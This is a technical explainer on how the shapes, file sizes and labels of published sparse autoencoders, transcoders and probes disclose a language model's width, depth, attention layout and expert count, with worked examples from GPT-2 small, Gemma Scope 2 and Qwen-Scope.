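# What released sparse autoencoders, transcoders and probes disclose about a model's architecture and scale

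## A model's dimensions and the tools trained on them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. Researchers often study language models by training small add-on networks on the models' internal activity. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders split that activity into thousands of separate concepts. Probes test it for a single property, such as deception. An interpretability artifact is any of these trained tools, including its weights (the numbers it learned) and configuration files.

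Companies and academics publish sparse autoencoders, transcoders and probes so that others can use them. Some of a tool's dimensions have to match those of its model, so anyone who has the tool learns something about the model. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because its dimensions are already public, but it might matter for a closed model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described autoencoders for Anthropic's closed model Claude 3 Sonnet but left out the model's size for safety and competitive reasons. How much a release would reveal depends on which numbers define a model and which of those its tools have to share.

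### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text first passes through a tokenizer, which cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer counts a leading space as part of the word, so "Hello" is token 15496 at the very start of a text and token 18435 after a space, as Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation shows. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and their files.)

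The model looks up each token in an embedding table and gets a vector, a list of numbers with 768 entries in GPT-2 small. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel between layers. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input, computes a result, and adds that result back through another matrix. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. The stream's length, which is the model's width, d, stays the same from the first layer to the last. It ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

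Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block's heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, and each head works in a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer with 64 dimensions each. The MLP block handles one token at a time. It expands the vector into a longer hidden one, typically four times the width, applies a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original width. The number of layers is the depth, L, which is 12 for GPT-2 small. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

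Many recent models use a mixture of experts (MoE), which replaces the single MLP block in each layer with many MLP blocks, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains that these models therefore have two sizes: the total number of parameters and the number that are active for any one token. The open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion total parameters and 3.3 billion active ones, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), because only 8 of the 128 experts in each layer run for each token. The router is usually one small matrix with a row for each expert and a column for each dimension of the stream.

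### Where the 12 in 12·L·d² comes from

A dense transformer, one without experts, has roughly 12·L·d² parameters outside its embeddings. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derive this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by counting only the large matrices.

Attention uses four weight matrices per layer. Three produce the queries, keys and values, the vectors that determine which tokens a head copies from and what it copies. The fourth projects the result back into the residual stream. If the heads together span the full width d, each matrix is d × d, so attention has 4d² parameters. The MLP block has two matrices, one from d to 4d and one from 4d back to d, for another 8d². The total is 12d² parameters per layer, or 12Ld² for L layers.

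For GPT-2 small, the rule gives 12 × 12 × 768², or about 85 million parameters. The embedding table adds 50,257 × 768, or about 38.6 million. GPT-2 reuses this table to compute its final scores, so it counts only once. A second table, for the 1,024 text positions, adds 0.8 million. The total is 124 million, the figure on Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card.

The factor of 12 holds only when the attention heads and MLP block have the standard sizes relative to the model's width. Kaplan and colleagues' general formula is 2·d·L·(2a + m), where a is the combined size of the heads and m is the hidden size of the MLP block. Many newer models use a gated MLP with three matrices instead of two, which still has 8d² parameters only if the hidden size drops to 8/3 of the width. Many also share keys and values between heads, which shrinks two of the four attention matrices.

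The rule for estimating parameter count from width fails for mixture-of-experts layers. *MoRE* (2026) counts 3·M·d·s parameters in the MLP part of such a layer, where d is the model's width, M is the number of experts and s is each expert's hidden size. The width doesn't determine M or s.

### The tools and the shapes of their matrices

A matrix must have a side of length d if it multiplies a vector of length d, or if its output has to match such a vector or be added to it. Everything that a tool's weights necessarily disclose about a model's shape follows from this requirement.

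In the table, x is the residual stream vector for one token at one layer, and F is the dictionary size (the number of features the tool learns). E and D are matrices, and b and c are biases (constants the tool adds).

| Tool | What it computes | What it learns, with shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | f = ReLU(E·x + b), then x̂ = D·f + c, where x̂ should match x | E: F × d; b: F; D: d × F; c: d |
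| Transcoder | f = ReLU(E·x + b), then ŷ = D·f + c, where ŷ should match the MLP block's output for x | E: F × d; b: F; D: d × F; c: d |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | fₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ·xₖ) at each layer k, then ŷₗ = the sum of Dₖₗ·fₖ over all k ≤ l | one E per layer, each F × d; one D for each pair k ≤ l, each d × F |
| Linear probe | score = w·x + b | w: d; b: a single number |

In an SAE, each row of E computes x's score for one feature, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and the decoder sums these directions, weighted by the features' scores. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and feature activity, so only a few features are active for any given token.

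All the common variants of the sparse autoencoder keep these matrix shapes. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and keep only the k highest scores, but use the same two matrices. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, write both matrices transposed, with the encoder as d × F, but this is only a difference in notation. The dictionary is nearly always much larger than the vector, so the smaller dimension can be taken as the model's width. The decoder bias has length d and can confirm this.

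A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, rather than to reconstruct its own input as an SAE does. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two larger models, and note that they differ from SAEs only in the training objective. A transcoder therefore can't be distinguished from an SAE by its shapes. Because it bypasses the block's hidden layer, its shapes also don't reveal that layer's size.

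A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also discloses how many MLP blocks a model has, which equals its number of layers if every layer has one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the CLT one layer per MLP block, and each feature writes to the MLP output of its own layer and every later one. A CLT for a 12-layer model with an MLP block in every layer therefore has 12 encoders and 78 decoders, which anyone can count. One of the paper's models has 18 layers but no MLP block in the first, so its CLT has 17 layers.

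Probes are by far the smallest of these tools. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced them for image models in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, with one row of weights per class. A probe for a yes-or-no question needs only one vector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages the probe's score over all the tokens in a text, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits a separate probe at each of six layers, but both use vectors of length d. A linear probe for GPT-2 small would have 769 numbers (768 weights and a bias), and it would disclose the model's width as surely as an SAE with tens of millions.

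The model dimensions that a tool shares depend on which activations it was trained on. An SAE trained on an MLP block's hidden layer has that layer's size as one of its dimensions, about 4d in a standard model, where d is the width of the residual stream. An SAE trained on the residual stream shares only d, and its dimensions are the same whether the layer below it contains one MLP block or 128 experts.

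The length of a probe doesn't reveal a layer's full width if the probe was trained on a reduced version of the activations. Alain and Bengio suggested doing this for image-model layers with millions of values, using either a random subset of the values or a compressed version of them. But anyone who wants to use a probe on compressed activations also needs the compression matrix, and one dimension of that matrix is the layer's full width.

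### GPT-2 small, from the file sizes

*GPT2 Small SAEs*, released by Joseph Bloom (account name jbloom), contains 12 SAEs for the model's residual stream. The description gives an expansion factor of 32, so each SAE has 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream, or 32 × 768 = 24,576 features.

If the description were missing, two file sizes would be enough to work out the model's width. In *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, Bloom's later upload of the same tools, the folder for one SAE lists a 151 MB weights file and a 98.4 kB file of sparsity statistics. At four bytes per number, the weights file has room for about 37.75 million numbers and the statistics file for about 24,600, which is consistent with one per feature. An SAE has 2·d·F + F + d numbers, where d is the model's width and F is the number of features, so d must lie within a few units of 768. Attention heads usually have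 64 or 128 dimensions each and together usually span the width, so the width is usually a multiple of 64, and 768 is the only one in range.

This is unnecessary, though, because the weights are in the safetensors format. Each safetensors file opens with a header that lists the name, number type and shape of every array in it. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* gives a short script that fetches the header without downloading the weights.

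### What is encoded, what is labelled and what is inferred

A full release usually includes a configuration file with the tool's settings as well as the weights. It may also include code for training or running the tool, and example texts for each feature, often on a web page that anyone can browse. If the page marks individual tokens, it also shows where the tokenizer splits the text. Gao and colleagues published code, a full suite of autoencoders and a feature visualizer for GPT-2 small. Some of these materials disclose facts with much more certainty than others.

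An encoded fact is one that a tool's weights cannot work without. Bloom's SAEs encode GPT-2's width, 768. They also encode the dictionary size, but Bloom chose that number, so it is not a fact about GPT-2. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) encodes both the model's width and its number of MLP blocks. A publisher who wants to keep an encoded fact secret has to withhold the tool or change how it works.

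A release can also disclose facts through labels that someone added. In another collection of GPT-2 small autoencoders on Hugging Face, each file name gives the model, the dictionary size, the reading point and a layer number from 0 to 11. The page for one of Bloom's SAEs on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing features, lists the layer, the reading point, the training dataset and a context size of 128 tokens (Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB*). The matrices can be multiplied without these labels, but users of an open-weight model need the layer and the reading point to feed the tool the right vectors. Outsiders have no vectors from a closed model to feed it, so the publisher could remove the labels without making the tool much less useful to them.

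Facts inferred by calculation are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Gao and colleagues say that their GPT-2 small autoencoders read layer 8, three quarters of the way through the model. If layers are counted from zero, layer 8 is the ninth, and nine is three quarters of twelve, so L = 12. This inference is solid because counting from one would give an impossible depth of 10⅔ layers. The number of heads is less certain. Dividing the model's width of 768 by 64 dimensions per head gives the correct 12, but assuming 128 dimensions per head would give 6, and an SAE provides no evidence for either head size.

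Width alone barely constrains a model's parameter count, which is the number people most want. Kaplan and colleagues trained a transformer with 207 layers and a width of 768, the same width as GPT-2 small. By the 12·L·d² rule it has about 1.47 billion parameters, 17 times as many as GPT-2 small, but a residual stream SAE with 24,576 features would have exactly the same shape for both. Performance doesn't help much either, because it depends only weakly on shape. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss (prediction error) of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

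## Gemma Scope 2: what the files of a complete release show

A release that covers every layer of a model discloses the model's depth as well as its width, which together allow a first estimate of its size. Google DeepMind published such a release, Gemma Scope 2, on 19 December 2025. It covers Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gemma 3's dimensions are public, so anyone can check estimates made from the released tools against them.

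### Two generations of tools

To Google DeepMind's knowledge, Gemma Scope 2 was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab (*Gemma Scope 2* announcement, 2025). The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to make it.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper, describes SAEs trained at three points in every layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after the MLP output is added. Every layer also has transcoders, with and without a skip connection (a direct linear path from input to output). Four layers of each model have a wider choice of dictionary sizes, up to about a million features for the residual stream. The same four layers also share crosscoders, which are autoencoders whose features can span several layers. The 270M and 1B models also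 have cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Each tool comes in separate versions for the base and chat-tuned models.

For the base 27B model, the set of SAEs that covers every layer contains 744, one for each combination of 62 layers, three reading points, two dictionary sizes and two sparsity settings (how many features are active at once).

The first Gemma Scope was less complete. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covered every layer of the 2B and 9B models of the previous generation, Gemma 2, but only the residual stream at three layers of the 27B model. Only the 2B model had transcoders. Even so, the release contained over 2,000 SAEs, counting each sparsity setting separately, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) now presents a successor to Gemma 3 as well.

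### The shapes for the 27B model

Suppose Google DeepMind had kept Gemma 3 secret and published only the tools. Hugging Face hosts them in ten repositories, one for each model size and version. Each kind of tool has its own folder, according to Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4B chat model.

The table gives the shapes for the 27B model with the smallest available dictionary, which has 16,384 features for most tools and 65,536 for crosscoders. The last row uses the 270M model because the 27B model has no CLT. Each SAE also has the usual biases and a threshold for every feature.

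| Tool and folder | Encoder | Decoder | What the shapes disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream SAE (resid_post) | 16,384 × 5,376 | 5,376 × 16,384 | Width |
| Attention-output SAE (attn_out) | 16,384 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 16,384 | Number of heads times head size |
| MLP-output SAE (mlp_out) | 16,384 × 5,376 | 5,376 × 16,384 | Width |
| Skip-transcoder (transcoder) | 16,384 × 5,376 | 5,376 × 16,384, plus a 5,376 × 5,376 skip matrix | Width |
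| Crosscoder (crosscoder) | 65,536 features, each reading 5,376 numbers from one of four layers | Up to four vectors of 5,376 numbers per feature | Width |
| CLT for the 270M model (clt) | 18 encoders, each with 640 columns | 171 decoders, each with 640 rows | Width and depth |

A single residual stream SAE reveals the model's width, 5,376, and nothing else about the model. The full set also shows the depth, because it covers every layer. McDougall and colleagues number the layers from 0, so the highest number, 61, means there are 62 layers. Removing the numbers from the file names wouldn't hide the depth, because there are four all-layer residual SAEs per layer (two dictionary sizes, two sparsity settings), and an outsider could count the 248 files and divide by four.

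The MLP-output SAEs have the same shapes as the residual ones, but a full set of them also shows that every layer has an MLP block. A full set of attention SAEs shows the same for attention blocks. An MLP block in every layer can't be assumed, since one of the models that Ameisen and colleagues studied has none in its first layer.

A skip-transcoder, unlike an ordinary transcoder, is easy to tell from an SAE because it has a skip matrix, W. Its output is ŷ = D·f + c + W·x. W turns a vector of the stream's length into another of the same length, so it is square, with sides equal to the model's width. The file names also show the skip connection. On Neuronpedia, the path of one 27B transcoder ends in "layer_10_width_262k_l0_small_affine", which gives the layer, the dictionary size ("width" here means the transcoder's width, not the model's), the sparsity setting and the presence of a skip connection.

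The 27B crosscoders work on the residual stream at layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Each feature reads from one of these layers and writes to that layer and the later ones among the four. Placed end to end, the four vectors have 4 × 5,376 = 21,504 numbers, which is coincidentally also the width of the hidden layer in the model's MLP blocks. An outsider who found 21,504 in a crosscoder file might therefore infer the correct MLP width from a number that is actually the combined length of the four vectors.

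A CLT alone is enough to determine the model's depth. The one for the 270M model has 18 encoders and 18 × 19 / 2 = 171 decoders, which matches the model's 18 layers. Deeper models need more decoders, so their CLTs take more compute to train.

### What the attention SAEs show

McDougall and colleagues' SAEs in the attn_out folder read the joined outputs of the attention heads, although the folder name suggests the attention block's final output. Each head produces a short vector for the current token, and the model joins these vectors end to end. In the 27B model, the joined vector has 4,096 numbers, from 32 heads with 128 dimensions each. A last matrix, W_O, then converts it to the block's final output, which has the length of the residual stream.

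Lieberum and colleagues used the same reading point in 2024, and both the labels and the file sizes confirm it. Neuronpedia's *24-GEMMASCOPE-ATT-65K* page lists the reading point of one of the 2024 SAEs as "attn.hook_z", a common code name for the head outputs before W_O. In Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-att* repository, one folder holds six attention SAEs with 16,384 features each and takes up 3.22 GB. At four bytes per number, each SAE has about 134 million numbers, so the vector it reads must have between 4,087 and 4,100 entries, and the only multiple of 64 in that range is 4,096.

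The shape of an attention SAE therefore gives the number of heads multiplied by the size of each head, but not either number separately. A length of 4,096 could mean 64 heads of 64 dimensions, 32 of 128 or 16 of 256. Gemma 3 27B has 32 heads of 128, while Gemma 2 9B has 16 of 256. Head size can also differ within a family. The heads of Gemma 3 4B have 256 dimensions, and anyone who assumed the same for Gemma 3 27B would conclude that it has 16 heads instead of 32.

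The product is still useful because width alone would have been misleading. If the heads, at 128 dimensions each, added up to the full width of 5,376, there would be 42 of them, but Gemma's heads don't add up to the width. This can surprise even people with full access to the models. In *head_dim in config*, a discussion on the 270M model's Hugging Face page, a user who expected the head size to be the width divided by the number of heads asks how it can be 256 when the width is 640.

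The head size might be recoverable from the values of the learned weights rather than their shapes. If a feature comes mostly from one head, the large entries in its decoder column should fall in that head's slice of the vector. Across thousands of features, the boundaries between slices might become visible. How well this would work depends on how many features come mostly from one head.

The files do not reveal the number of key-value heads. In Gemma 3 27B, each pair of heads shares one set of keys and values, so there are 16 sets for 32 heads. Every head still produces its own output, so the joined vector has 4,096 entries regardless of the number of sets. A competitor would like to know this number because it affects the cost of running the model. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and fewer sets use less memory. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report*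 (2025), storing them for a text of 32,768 tokens raises the 27B model's memory use from 54.0 GB to 72.7 GB.

### What the weights leave out

The files do not show the hidden size of the MLP block, 21,504, because none of the MLP tools in the release reads the hidden layer itself. This is the most important omission for anyone trying to work out the model's size.

No tool has a dimension that depends on the vocabulary size, about 262,000 entries, because the tools all work on vectors between the embedding table and the final matrix that scores tokens. Web pages about the features reveal more of the vocabulary. For one feature of a 27B residual SAE, Neuronpedia lists the tokens that the feature makes less likely, which include pieces of Russian, Arabic and Malayalam. Such a list requires the model's final matrix as well as the SAE, so only someone with access to the model can make it. Enough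 of these pages would expose a good part of Gemma 3's vocabulary, and therefore that of Gemini 2.0, a closed model that uses the same tokenizer.

The weights don't show the model's context length either. An SAE processes one token's vector at a time, and its matrices are the same size whether a text has ten tokens or 128,000, the most that Gemma 3 27B supports. The text lengths that appear around the release describe how people used the tools. McDougall and colleagues evaluated theirs on texts of 1,024 tokens, and the example texts on Neuronpedia are 256 or 512 tokens long. An outsider who took any of these for the model's limit would underestimate it by a factor of more than a hundred.

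Gemma 3 reduces the computing resources needed for long contexts by limiting attention in most layers. Five of every six layers are local, meaning their heads attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. The sixth is global, and its heads can attend to the whole text. Heads in both kinds of layer produce outputs of the same length, so the SAEs have the same shapes throughout.

Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-12b* page can also show something about the architecture that the weights don't. It has a viewer for attention heads, which is not part of Gemma Scope 2, that selects heads by a chosen measure. One selection includes heads in layers 5, 11, 17, 29 and 47. These numbers differ by multiples of six, so a reader who knew nothing about Gemma's attention could suspect that every sixth layer is special. If the model repeats a pattern of five local layers followed by one global layer, starting at layer 0, all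 five of these layers are global.

The files also don't show how much data the model was trained on. The Gemma Team trained the 27B model on 14 trillion tokens and taught it to imitate the predictions of a larger model. McDougall and colleagues used text from the same distribution for their SAEs, but that doesn't show how much of it the model had seen. The tools' weights also don't reveal the 417-million-parameter vision encoder that turns images into input for the 27B model.

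### Estimating the size from width and depth

For 62 layers and a width of 5,376, the 12·L·d² rule gives 12 × 62 × 5,376², or about 21.5 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists 25.6 billion parameters outside the embeddings, so the estimate is 16% too low. The embedding table has another 1.4 billion parameters and the vision encoder 0.4 billion, which brings the total to 27.4 billion.

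The gap arises because the rule underestimates the MLP parameters and overestimates the attention parameters. Gemma 3 has gated MLP blocks, but their hidden layers are four times the model's width instead of 8/3, so each block has 12d² parameters rather than 8d². Over 62 layers, this adds 7.2 billion to the rule's estimate. The attention heads span only 4,096 dimensions and each pair shares keys and values, so the four attention matrices have about 2.3d² parameters instead of 4d². This subtracts 3.1 billion, which brings the total to the published 25.6 billion.

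An outsider with Gemma Scope 2 could make only the attention part of this correction, which would make the estimate less accurate. The attention SAEs show that the heads span 4,096 dimensions, which implies between 2.7 and 5.5 billion attention parameters, depending on how many heads share keys and values. Adding the standard 8d² for each MLP block gives a total of 17.1 to 19.8 billion. The original estimate was closer because its attention error partly offset its MLP error.

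The rule is much less accurate for the previous generation. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers and a width of 4,608, but its MLP hidden layers are eight times that width.

| | 12·L·d² rule | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention parameters per layer | 4d² | 2.3d² | 2.7d² |
| MLP parameters per layer | 8d² | 12d² | 24d² |
| Estimate from width and depth | | 21.5 billion | 11.7 billion |
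| Actual size without embeddings | | 25.6 billion | 26.0 billion |

The two models are almost the same size, yet the rule's estimate for one is nearly twice its estimate for the other, so its error of only 16% for Gemma 3 was partly luck. If the hidden layer of a gated MLP can be 8/3 to 8 times the width, a dense model with Gemma 3 27B's width, depth and attention length could have 17 to 48 billion parameters outside its embeddings. That range is useful to someone who has no idea of the model's size, but a competitor who already had a rough figure from the model's price and speed wouldn't learn much from it.

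The calculation is unnecessary for the real release. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page links to ten repositories with names such as "gemma-scope-2-27b-pt", and the "27b" is a better estimate of the model's size than anything in the weights. A company with a secret model would choose names that don't reveal its size.

### Releases that cover only some layers

Lieberum and colleagues note that earlier SAE research on modern models normally focused on the residual stream at a single layer, and that many of these models were proprietary. A single-layer release gives the model's width as exactly as a full suite does, but it gives only a lower bound on the depth. If the SAE reads layer n, counting from zero, the model has at least n + 1 layers.

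This bound can be far below the actual number of layers. Google's *gemma-scope-27b-pt-res*, the 2024 repository for Gemma 2 27B, has folders for layers 10, 22 and 34. These show that the model has at least 35 layers, but it has 46. With 35 layers, the 12·L·d² rule gives 8.9 billion parameters, about a third of the actual number.

But researchers rarely choose layers at random, so an outsider can use their choices to estimate a model's depth. Layers 10, 22 and 34 of the 27B model are evenly spaced, which suggests that they lie about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through. Counting from zero, layer 22 is the twenty-third layer, and doubling 23 gives the correct depth of 46. Lieberum and colleagues trained their largest dictionaries for the other two Gemma 2 models on layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. The same method gives the correct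 depths of 26 and 42.

A release's description sometimes states where in the model a layer sits. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* releases a crosscoder with about 16,000 features that compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B "at the middle layer". Anyone who also knows the layer's number can double it to get the model's depth to within a layer or two.

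The labels in Gemma Scope 2 are even more precise. McDougall and colleagues chose four layers at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth, which are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model. If the percentages are rounded to the nearest layer, 85% falls on layer 53 only in a model with 62 layers, since 61 would give 52 and 63 would give 54. The other three layers also fit a depth of 62. A single SAE labelled "layer 53, 85% depth" would therefore have disclosed the number of layers as surely as the complete suite does. To keep the depth secret, Google DeepMind would have had to leave out either the layer number or the percentage.

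## Qwen-Scope: what is visible of a mixture-of-experts model

The Gemma 3 models are dense. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has more architectural details that a developer could keep private, including how many experts each layer has and how many of them run at once. On 30 April 2026, Alibaba released Qwen-Scope, a suite of SAEs for seven of its open-weight Qwen models. Two of these, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, are MoE models, and comparing the SAEs with the models' public configurations shows which details the SAEs leave out.

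### Fourteen groups of autoencoders

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang et al., 2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs, two for each model. Each group has one SAE per layer, for a total of 544, and all of them read the residual stream. For a dense model, the two groups differ only in whether 50 or 100 features are active at a time. Each MoE model has one group with 32,768 features per SAE and another with 131,072, which the team added to capture finer detail. Alibaba Cloud says the SAEs were trained on 0.5 billion tokens from the models' own pretraining data.

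| Model | Type | Layers | Width | Features per SAE | 12·L·d² estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dense | 28 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 1.4 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 36 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 7.2 billion |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Dense | 24 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 1.2 billion |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 32 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 6.4 billion |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | 64 | 5,120 | 81,920 | 20.1 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 48 | 2,048 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 2.4 billion |
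| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | 40 | 2,048 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 2.0 billion |

An outsider could work out the model's width without opening a file. In the repository name "SAE-Res-Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base-W32K-L0_50", "Res" is the reading point, "W32K" the dictionary size and "L0_50" the number of active features. The model's width is the dictionary size divided by the expansion factor, which is 16. The K must stand for 1,024, because 32,000 / 16 would give a width of 2,000, which isn't a multiple of 64. The width is therefore 32,768 / 16 = 2,048. The larger dictionary, with 131,072 features and an expansion factor of 64, gives the same result.

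Qwen, Alibaba's model team, makes the calculation unnecessary by listing the width, the 48 layers and the shape of every matrix in its description of the larger SAEs. The description doesn't mention experts. The 48 files hold about 25.8 billion numbers, nearly as many as the model has, but no array has a dimension of 128, the number of experts in each layer.

The most informative label is the model's name, in which "30B-A3B" means 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. Neither figure can be determined from the SAE weights.

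### How the experts disappear into a sum

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, eight of a layer's 128 experts process each token. Each of the eight reduces the token's vector from 2,048 numbers to a hidden layer of 768 and converts the result back to 2,048. The MoE block then adds up the eight outputs, weighted by the router:

y = g₁·u₁ + g₂·u₂ + … + g₈·u₈

Here each u is one expert's output and each g is its router weight. Their weighted sum, y, has 2,048 numbers, as does each expert's output. The model adds y to the residual stream just as a dense model adds the output of its single MLP block. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) uses one equation for both cases.

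An MoE block adds its experts' outputs into one vector, so an SAE has the same shape whether it reads the block's output or the residual stream. As Bistras and Johnson (2026) point out in *The Router Already Knows*, a dictionary at the block's output has access only to the combined result. By contrast, a model joins the outputs of its attention heads end to end, which is why the attention SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 show the combined size of the heads.

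Four of the seven Qwen models have a width of 2,048, so their SAEs with 32,768 features have identical shapes, though one of these models has 1.7 billion parameters and another has 35 billion. Even a full set of SAEs may not show whether a model is dense or MoE. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares two models from the Allen Institute for AI that both have 16 layers and a width of 2,048. OLMo-2 1B is dense and has 1.5 billion parameters, while OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts per layer and 6.9 billion parameters. Residual stream SAEs for every layer of both models would match in number and shape.

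An outsider could still look for indirect signs that a model is MoE. Only the MoE models in Qwen-Scope have SAEs with an expansion factor of 64, but the team chose that factor, and it need not be related to experts. The two MoE models are also deep for their width. Their ratios of width to number of layers are 43 and 51, compared with 73 to 128 for the five dense models. But Gemma 3 270M, which is dense, has a ratio of only 36, so a low ratio is not a reliable sign of an MoE model.

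An SAE's learned values might reveal more about the model than their shapes do. Reblitz-Richardson found that the outputs of the MLP and MoE blocks vary 74 times less between texts in OLMoE than in OLMo-2. The decoder bias and other weights of an SAE trained on a block's output depend on the scale of this variation. But other differences between the two models could contribute to the gap, and SAEs like Alibaba's read the whole residual stream, of which one block's output is a small part.

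### Why the estimate lands near the active parameters

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 12·L·d² rule gives 12 × 48 × 2,048², or about 2.4 billion parameters. That is 27% below the 3.3 billion active parameters listed on Qwen's model card and about 8% of the 30.5 billion total. Someone who had only the SAEs could easily mistake the model for a small dense one.

The public configuration explains the result. The 32 attention heads have 128 dimensions each, which together span twice the model's width, but they share only four sets of keys and values. This gives 4.5d² attention parameters per layer, close to the 4d² in the rule. Each expert has three 2,048 × 768 matrices, or 1.125d² parameters. The eight active experts together have 9d² parameters, compared with 8d² for an MLP block in the rule.

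| Part of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Active for one token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, per layer | 4.5d² | 4.5d² |
| Experts, per layer | 9d² | 144d² |
| All 48 layers | 2.7 billion | 29.9 billion |
| With embeddings | 3.3 billion | 30.5 billion |

The rule works for the active parameters because the eight experts that run are together about the size of an ordinary MLP block. Developers don't have to choose that size, though similar choices seem common. For OLMoE, the rule gives 0.8 billion parameters, compared with an active count of 1.3 billion. For Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 30 layers and a width of 2,816, it gives 2.9 billion, compared with the roughly 4 billion active parameters indicated by "A4B" in the name. Across these two models and Alibaba's two MoE models, the estimate is between 62% and 73% of the active count. Four models is a small sample, but an outsider who knew that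 a model was an MoE could use this pattern to guess roughly how much computation the model needs per token.

The shapes of the residual stream SAEs do not reveal the model's total parameter count. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer. With 64, it would have 15 billion parameters outside its embeddings, and with 512 it would have 117 billion. Having 512 experts per layer is realistic, since Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next does according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). All these versions could route each token to eight experts, and their residual stream SAEs would have the same shapes.

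### Tools that read the router

A probe on the router's scores does disclose the number of experts. In *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) trained one on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a related model that also takes images, to detect questions about objects missing from the picture, such as the color of a dog when there is no dog. The probe's input is a single vector of the router's probabilities for all 128 experts in each of the 48 layers, so the probe has 48 × 128 = 6,144 weights and a bias.

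An outsider who knew from a set of SAEs that the model has 48 layers could divide 6,144 by 48 and get 128 experts per layer. Without the depth, 6,144 could also mean 64 layers with 96 experts each, or an ordinary probe on a model with a width of 6,144. The probe also doesn't show that eight experts run per token, because it reads the probabilities before the router selects experts.

A developer who wanted to keep the expert count secret could publish a different probe that performs almost as well. Guo and colleagues measured performance by ROC-AUC, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The router probe scored 0.9988, and a probe on the last layer's hidden state, with only 2,048 inputs, scored 0.9980. A router probe restricted to the 500 most useful probabilities scored 0.9984. Its length would not reveal the expert count, but users would need a list of which experts to read, and the highest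 expert number on that list would set a lower bound on the count.

Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, give another reason to prefer the residual stream. They trained probes on router scores in eight MoE models, and the probes could tell correct reasoning steps from wrong ones, with scores of 0.80 to 0.88 on the same scale. To test whether this information affects a model's own judgment of a step, they replaced part of the model's internal activity during that judgment with activity recorded from a correct or a wrong step in another problem.

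Replacing the residual stream at one layer moved the judgment toward the inserted step's correctness in eight of nine models, while replacing the router scores at every layer did so in only one. The residual stream is therefore the more effective place to influence such judgments, although the experts are not visible there.

### Tools for single experts

When each expert has its own tool, the number of tools discloses the number of experts. Reblitz-Richardson trained 1,024 linear probes for moral content in OLMoE, one for each expert in each of the 16 layers, which implies 64 experts per layer. Each probe has 2,048 weights and a bias, so a single one could be mistaken for a residual stream probe.

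These probes were also largely interchangeable. All but four were more than 75% accurate, and in the best layer they averaged 93%. An ordinary probe on a whole layer reached 99%, so a developer who only needed a detector would have no reason to release the other 1,024.

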